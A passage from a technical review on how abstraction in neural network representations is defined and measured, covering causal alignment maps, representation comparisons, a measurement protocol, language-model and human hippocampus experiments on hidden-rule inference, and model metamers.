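The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map: sets of units, linear maps and reversible neural networks. They first tested them on a three-layer network trained on a version of the matching task with vectors in place of shapes. For two of the algorithms they tested, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer with reversible networks, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer keeps the algorithms' variables in that layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

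They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the two names. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was perfect for untrained models of every size. The algorithm could also be aligned, less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

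These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They show that a high score can come from the map instead of the network. However, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input into its intermediate variable, even with the reversible network as the map, probably because that map was too small. The learned maps for the Pythia models also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

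Causal definitions therefore need to constrain format as much as informational ones do. They can do this by limiting the permitted maps, just as usable information limits the permitted decoders. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that researchers who use probes never solved either.

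With linear maps, the causal test also depends on the layer's geometry. In code B, copying the shape coordinate from a red circle into a blue square gives exactly the vector for a blue circle. In code C, written as (s, c, s·c), the same swap gives (−1, −1, −1), which no input produces. The network may still respond to this vector as the algorithm would, but its behaviour on real inputs does not show whether it does. Sutter and colleagues cite a related finding by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects may come from the evaluation method.

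### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but do not think it refutes the causal account. They compare the theorem to arguments by Putnam and Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Under their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. They argue that even a strange map provides real control, since someone who has it can intervene on the network and correctly predict its answer. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation could offer if the purpose is only to explain one fixed behaviour of one network.

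But researchers usually want to predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too. This requires the child's internal state for "same" to respond correctly to arrows, which is unlikely if the state is defined only by a complicated map fitted to shapes and faces. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore require a good explanation to use features native to how the system works and generalizes.

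Some evidence supports this standard. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. They also knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. The failure on unseen names shows that the standard can reject some of the alignments that worry Sutter and colleagues.

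The reply makes causal abstraction depend on something like cross-condition generalization, with the alignment map in place of the classifier. But this does not exclude every suspicious map. If the network that reports shape also encoded position, as in code D, the map that multiplies shape by colour would work just as well in new positions. To reject this map, we must also prefer simple maps or algorithms without needless steps.

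A similar preference is needed to explain errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can sometimes be wrong. Suppose a network solves the matching task except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents this pair. But an algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no mistake. The simpler algorithm, without the exception, can be the better explanation only if we judge explanations by more than accuracy.

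*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under interventions from the correspondence between blocks of variables and concepts that a constructive abstraction also needs. Agreement under interventions does not determine where in a network each high-level variable is located, and a change of coordinates may not preserve the correspondence. In the example with code B, the network behaves the same way in both coordinate systems, but the colour coordinate affects the answer only in the second.

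### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) apply the causal definition to representations. They use a three-step test to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm when nobody knows what that algorithm is. They count two algorithms as equivalent if the networks that implement one also implement the other.

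1. Make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure the distance between two networks by how badly linear maps predict the activations of each from those of the other.
3. Count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. The score, called congruity, is 0 if this always happens and 1 if it happens half the time.

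They checked the method on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so they gave mostly the same answers. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

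Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect algorithms to geometry. If d is the linear distance between two networks' representations, the distance between their algorithms is at least

(d − e)/(L + 1),

where e collects the approximation errors and the difference between the networks' outputs, and L limits how fast a representation can change as the underlying circuit changes. With d = 0.5, e = 0.1 and L = 1, the algorithms differ by at least 0.2. A bound in the other direction shows that similar representations imply similar algorithms, but only if each algorithm has a narrow range of implementations. If all alignments are allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes that range as wide as possible, and the second bound becomes uninformative.

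Using linear distance also affects which networks count as similar. A linear map can turn code C into code B but not the reverse, so the method could separate two networks that use shape and colour in the same way but arrange them differently. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear comparisons may describe curved representations poorly, and suggest that a more general theory would need a broader definition of a representation and a broader measure of similarity.

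## How to test the definitions on measured representations

Each definition of abstraction comes with a reason to care about it, and experiments can test that reason even though the definition itself can't be false in the way a theory can. Supporters of the discarding view expect networks that drop irrelevant detail to handle new cases better, and supporters of the geometric view expect the same of networks with parallel directions. An experiment can test either expectation by changing one property of a layer while holding the others fixed.

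### A protocol for one layer

Suppose we want to know how abstractly one layer of an image model represents shape.

1. Choose the factor, the contexts and the nuisances, and show every combination equally often. Cubes and spheres in two colours and four positions make 16 combinations, and 100 pictures of each make 1,600. The balance makes colour and position independent of shape, so a decoder cannot use redness as a substitute for shape. Set some pictures of each combination aside for testing.
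2. Record the layer's activation vectors and fix a noise level for every measurement of information, such as the highest one that leaves the network's accuracy unchanged.
3. Estimate the usable information about shape with a decoder of a stated type, such as a linear one with a limit on its weights, trained on all 16 combinations. If the decoder gives the right shape a probability of 0.9 on every test picture, its average surprise is 0.15 bits and the estimate is 0.85 bits.
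4. Estimate a lower bound on the information about colour and position, with shape held fixed, using the strongest decoder available.
5. Measure transfer. Train a shape decoder on red objects, test it on blue ones, and then swap the colours. Do the same across positions, and compute the parallelism for the same contexts.
6. Intervene. Take the shape direction learned from red objects, copy the value along it from one run to another among blue objects (an interchange intervention), and count how often the network's answer changes as it should.

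Steps 3 to 5 produce the three numbers of the joint definition, and step 6 adds a causal test.

### Controls for uninteresting causes

A layer can score well on these measures for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Four comparisons help to rule them out.

- An untrained network with the same design shows how much of the score comes from the design and the inputs.
- The raw inputs show how much of the score was there before the network did anything, as with brightness.
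- Shuffled labels show what accuracy arises by chance. A linear classifier on 4,096 units can usually separate 1,600 pictures under any labelling at all, so only accuracy on new pictures is informative.
- Shuffled units show what transfer and parallelism arise without shared directions. Zeng and Wang, in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, reorder the units separately for each combination of factors. Each combination keeps its activation values, but its directions no longer match those of the others.

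Two further controls alter the layer itself. The first scrambles it without losing information. It splits the units into halves x and y, replaces x with x + F(y), and then replaces y with y + G(x), using the new x. Both steps are reversible for any F and G, for the same reason that the blocks of *i-RevNet* are.

In code B, for example, let F add 0 for red objects and 2 for blue ones, and let G square its input. The red square and circle move to (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the blue square and circle move to (3, 8) and (1, 0). The layer still holds 2 bits, and a linear decoder trained on all four objects can still read shape, but parallelism drops from 1 to 0.24. A classifier trained on red objects labels both blue ones as squares. The first step alone would leave parallelism at 1, because it moves both blue objects by the same amount.

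The experimenter must add any noise before the scrambling, because scrambling changes the distances between points, so noise added afterwards could erase different distinctions. If the experimenter inserts the inverse of the scrambling just after the layer, the network's answer to each input does not change.

The second control does the reverse by adding units that record a nuisance, such as position, with no outgoing connections. This turns code B into code D, which increases the nuisance information and leaves the shape direction unchanged.

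### What each definition predicts

The table starts from code B, in a network that reports shape by reading the first unit. Each entry shows whether a change makes the layer more abstract, less abstract or neither. The test for natural latents uses two photographs that share shape and colour but not position. The decoders are linear, and the causal test copies the value along one direction.

| Change to the layer | Discarded detail | Natural latent | Parallel directions | Usable information about shape | Causal role of shape |
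|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn code B into code C, then undo this in the next layer | same | same | less | same | same |
| Replace s with s·c, then undo this in the next layer | same | same | less | less | less |
| Add unconnected units for position | less | less | same | same | same |
| Remove the colour unit | more | less | same | same | same |
| Let later layers take shape from another pathway | same | same | same | same | less |

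No two columns are identical, so these five changes distinguish all the definitions. Removing colour is the only change that separates discarding from natural latents, because the photographs share their colour and a natural latent has to account for it. In the second row, copying s·c from another run gives the right shape only if both runs show the same colour, which happens half the time. The distance from the Hierarchical Feature Model follows another pattern, growing when code B becomes code C or gains position units and staying at zero under the other three changes.

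These entries follow from the definitions, so confirming them in a real network would only show that the measurements work. To learn which definition is useful, an experimenter also has to record an outcome that the measurements don't use, such as how well the whole network handles combinations missing from its training.

### Language models and a hidden rule

Zeng and Wang carried out several of these steps on language models, using a task that resembles the one Bernardi and colleagues gave to monkeys. Each session used four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". The correct response to each word was "left" or "right" and earned $25 or $5, while an incorrect response earned nothing. The correct responses to all four words reversed without warning every 15 to 32 trials.

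Someone who has understood this structure can reverse all four responses after a single surprise, while someone who has learned each word separately will get each one wrong once. A session counted as showing inference if accuracy on the first new word after the surprise was significantly above chance over the session's 10 to 16 blocks of trials.

The models received the history as text, with one line per trial. According to the methods, these lines always gave the correct response, whatever the model had chosen. A switch therefore appeared in a model's input as a line that contradicted the old rule, whereas people saw that their own choice had earned nothing.

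The open-weight sample was 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each run for 30 sessions. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83). Four proprietary models from 2025 showed it more often than the open-weight models, and people showed it most often.

However, the comparison with people is not quite fair. Zeng and Wang kept 41 of 58 participants, dropping those with overall accuracy below 80%. A person who relearned every word after each switch would make about four errors in a typical block of 23 or 24 trials, so their accuracy could not exceed about 83%, and a few lapses would exclude them. The models only had to do better than chance just before each switch.

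To study the geometry, Zeng and Wang sorted correct trials into eight conditions by context, response and reward. They combined the activations from all layers except the first and last, then measured decoding, transfer and parallelism for all 35 ways of splitting the conditions in half. The results for context were as follows.

| Time and measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
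|---|---|---|
| Before the word: decoding accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Before the word: transfer accuracy | 88% | 91% |
| Before the word: parallelism | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After the word: decoding accuracy | 73% | 86% |
| After the word: transfer accuracy | 58% | 67% |
| After the word: parallelism | 0.47 | 0.55 |

After the word appeared, the difference was largest in the top third of the layers, where decoding was 18 percentage points higher and transfer was 15.5 points higher in sessions with inference. The lower and middle layers showed weaker or inconsistent differences.

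Linear classifiers distinguished the four words with about 99% accuracy in both kinds of session, so the models did not have to discard word identity to represent context in a way that carried over between words. This agrees with the geometric view and is evidence against the view that abstraction requires discarding nuisance information, at least when the nuisance is word identity.

The values from before the word appeared are harder to explain with the geometric view. Context already transferred with 88% accuracy in sessions where the models failed to infer the switch, so a transferable direction did not guarantee that the model would use it in time. But these averages cover whole blocks, and most trials come long after a switch, when the recent lines make the context obvious. The models may have had a good context direction but updated it too slowly after a switch.

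Model size could also explain the differences in the table. Sessions with inference came disproportionately from larger models, and the significance test shuffled sessions across models. Comparing trials within the sessions that showed inference avoids most of this problem. In those sessions, the geometry of context, especially its parallelism, was weaker on trials the model got wrong.

### Training the behaviour and training the geometry

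In one of two kinds of fine-tuning, Zeng and Wang then trained the models to predict responses and rewards in sessions of the same task with other invented words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, the parallelism of context from 0.48 to 0.64, and transfer accuracy from 59% to 67%. Ordinary decoding accuracy also rose, from 75% to 87%, so training changed how much information about context could be decoded as well as the direction in which the models encoded it.

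The other method trained the geometry directly, with no language-modelling objective. For each of the three factors (context, response and reward), it computed the step between the factor's two values in each of the four settings of the other two factors, and trained the model to make these four steps parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first new word after a switch rose from 45% to 63%. Applying the method to the lowest third of the layers raised that accuracy by 5 points, which was not significant. The gain was 17 points for the middle third and 21 for the top third.

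This is the strongest evidence in the study that geometry contributes to the behaviour, because the experimenters changed the geometry and the behaviour changed too. But the training signal used the true context and the correct response for every trial, which the model has to work out. The method may have helped by making the model encode context more strongly, with parallelism as a side effect.

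A useful control would apply the same method to three unrelated groupings from the 35, chosen so that they also give each condition its own corner of a cube. If inference increased just as much, the benefit would not come from a parallel code for context. The study also has no untrained network for comparison and no test in which the context direction is copied from one run into another.

### The same task in people

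The task comes from research on the human brain. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) used it with pictures instead of invented words. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes 17 patients, 36 usable sessions and 2,694 neurons from six brain regions, including 494 in the hippocampus.

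In the hippocampus, the arrangement of the activity changed more clearly than how much a linear decoder could read from it. Within pairs of pictures, decoding accuracy for context was 63% in sessions without inference and 67% in sessions with it, which was not significantly different, but the decoding transferred from one pair to another only in sessions with inference. Decoding accuracy for picture identity was 73% without inference and 76% with it, again not significantly different, but transfer between contexts improved.

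This resembles the difference between codes C and B, but the statistical evidence is weak. Transfer improved both times (p = 0.012 and 0.041), but decoding also improved slightly (p = 0.065 and 0.13), so the recordings do not show that the amount of readable information stayed constant.

The average firing rate in the hippocampus was 60% lower in sessions with inference, or 32% lower after Courellis removed a few sessions with unusually high rates. The average distance between the two sides of a grouping also fell, but the distance for the context grouping grew from 4.3 to 5.0 spikes per second, which a single measure of overall activity would not have shown.

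The researchers verbally explained the hidden structure of the task to patients during a break of about four minutes between the first two sessions. Five patients who had not shown inference before showed it afterwards, and four still did not. The hippocampal geometry after instruction was similar to that of patients who had worked out the structure on their own.

Before the stimulus appeared, context was abstract in the human hippocampus only in sessions with inference, whereas in the language models it transferred well in both kinds of session. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models differ because the text of earlier trials remains available to them. The human results are limited because the analysis pooled neurons from different patients into one artificial population, and nobody manipulated the neurons to test whether the geometry caused the behaviour.

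*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports recordings from 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures under different questions. It attributes picture content and context to distinct groups of neurons. Parallelism does not require separate groups, because rotating the activation space can mix content and context within individual neurons without changing any angle.

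### Rules that do not depend on the words

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern of repetition as the factor and the vocabulary as the context. The pattern ABBA could appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". Each prompt gave a model two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third example. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify the pattern using one vocabulary, then tested it on a second vocabulary with no words in common. With six patterns, guessing would be right 17% of the time.

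Transfer was most accurate in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study. A classifier for the last visible word was less accurate at similar depths. Zhang and colleagues report the same overall pattern in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They conclude that the middle layers turn information about words into relational structure that later layers can reuse.

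The transfer result is good evidence for a pattern code that carries over to new words. The drop in word information is weaker evidence that the network discards words, because the classifiers take each layer's update, h_{l+1} − h_l, as input rather than the full state, h_{l+1}. Each layer in these models adds its update to the previous state, so if a layer adds only the pattern, the word is missing from the update but still present in the sum. To measure nuisance information, the researchers would have to decode the word from h_{l+1}.

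Zhang and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a peak. The two results are hard to compare because such estimators are biased and the studies measured different sets of points. Zhang and colleagues used the successive tokens that a model generated while solving 50 maths problems, while Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of thousands of unrelated texts. The fall also does not show that the pattern code has a low dimension, since the maths problems did not contain these patterns.

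For the causal test, the researchers ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads ranked high if their activity over time carried information jointly with other heads, and low if it mostly repeated what other heads carried. Accuracy on maths problems fell most when the researchers removed high-ranking heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed low-ranking heads first. This shows that the ranking identifies heads that matter for arithmetic reasoning, but not that the model solves the problems using the pattern code, which the researchers measured on a different task.

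### Inputs that a network treats as the same

Decoders can find only the nuisances that someone has labelled. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) avoided this limitation in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by constructing model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural input. In a network with code A, for example, a blue square in one corner is a metamer of a red square in another corner.

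To make a metamer, they recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, started from random noise, and adjusted the pixels step by step until the activations matched. They accepted the result only if the match was far closer than the match between random pairs of photographs and the network gave both images the same label. Later layers receive their input from the matched layer, so their activations match too.

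People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard image classifiers, they easily recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two speech networks gave similar results, as did image networks trained without labels.

Late layers therefore discard differences that people rely on to recognise an object. Measurements of mutual information would probably miss this, because they average over natural inputs. A network could be nearly minimal and sufficient for photographs and still classify some noise patterns as dogs, since such patterns almost never occur in the data.

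The networks differed in what they ignored. Other networks also failed to recognise most metamers generated from a standard network's late layers, and their success closely tracked that of people. If the task required a network to ignore these differences, other networks trained on it should ignore them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore particular to that network, which is a problem for any definition that equates abstraction with discarding information.

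Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes designed to fool it, made metamers easier to recognise for both people and other networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Even after adversarial training, late-layer metamers were harder to recognise than natural images. Among a large set of adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted these changes did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

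The activations match only approximately, so metamers show what a layer discards to within a certain tolerance. An invertible network has no exact metamers, but it could have approximate ones if it shrinks some differences between inputs enough. The search may also find some metamers more often than others. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass their test, which detects harmful invariances but doesn't check for useful ones.

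To test for abstraction, one could adapt the method to start from a picture of a blue sphere instead of noise and match the activations for a red cube. If the layer had code A, the picture could become a cube and stay blue, but with code D its colour and position would have to change as well. A later method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration (*MAME*), uses feedback from human observers to guide the search, whereas Feather and colleagues asked people to judge only the finished images.

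### An early attempt at a single number

Earlier brain-scan studies had found that more abstract tasks produce relatively more activity in brain regions far from sensory input. Gain and Siegelmann (2019) based a much simpler measure, the Cognitive Neural Activation metric, on this finding in *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*.

1. For each input, compute the entropy of its pixel values from a histogram.
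2. Add up the activations in each layer, before the nonlinearity, and fit a straight line to these sums as a function of depth. The slope is positive if activity grows towards the output.
3. Compute the correlation between entropy and slope over the whole data set.

The metric correlated strongly with test accuracy across 147 snapshots of networks with four designs, taken during training on six image collections. Snapshots from the same training run are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 147 separately trained networks would provide. A modified version also predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than several standard measures did, especially when some labels were wrong.

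The metric cannot separate the definitions of abstraction. Gain and Siegelmann had no ratings of how abstract each picture was, so they substituted entropy, which depends only on the input. In their data, an 8 has higher entropy than a 1 but is not more abstract. Shuffling a picture's pixels also leaves its histogram, and therefore its entropy, unchanged.

The sum over units loses even more information. In code C, exactly one unit is active for every object, so the sum is always 1 and contains no information about shape or colour. Reassigning the four activation vectors to different objects would not change the sum. The metric therefore cannot show what a layer encodes, whether the code transfers, or whether the network uses it.

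### Predictions that remain untested

None of these experiments changed the format of a layer while holding its information fixed. The scrambling control would do this if the experimenter left out the inverse and trained new later layers on the scrambled activations. The new layers should do worse on missing combinations than layers trained on the original activations if format matters, and equally well if only exact information matters.

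Adding nuisance units and retraining the later layers would test the discarding view. With few training examples, position will sometimes correlate with shape by chance, and the network could use the extra units to exploit this correlation, which disappears with many balanced examples. If the extra units lowered performance on small datasets but this effect vanished as the data grew, that would suggest that discarding detail helps networks learn from little data but isn't required for a transferable code.

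None of the experiments tested the theorem about natural latents either. A test would measure how many bits of uncertainty about one network's natural latent remain once another network's latent variables are known.

The causal test would be easy to add to the experiment with invented words. Copying the context direction from a run under one rule into a run under the other should reverse the model's response to all four words, including any it has not yet seen since the switch. The test would be most interesting in the sessions without inference, because context already transfers well there before the word appears. If the copied context changed the responses, the model would be failing to update the context after a switch. If it changed nothing, the model would have a context code that is abstract by the geometric definition but does not affect its answers.
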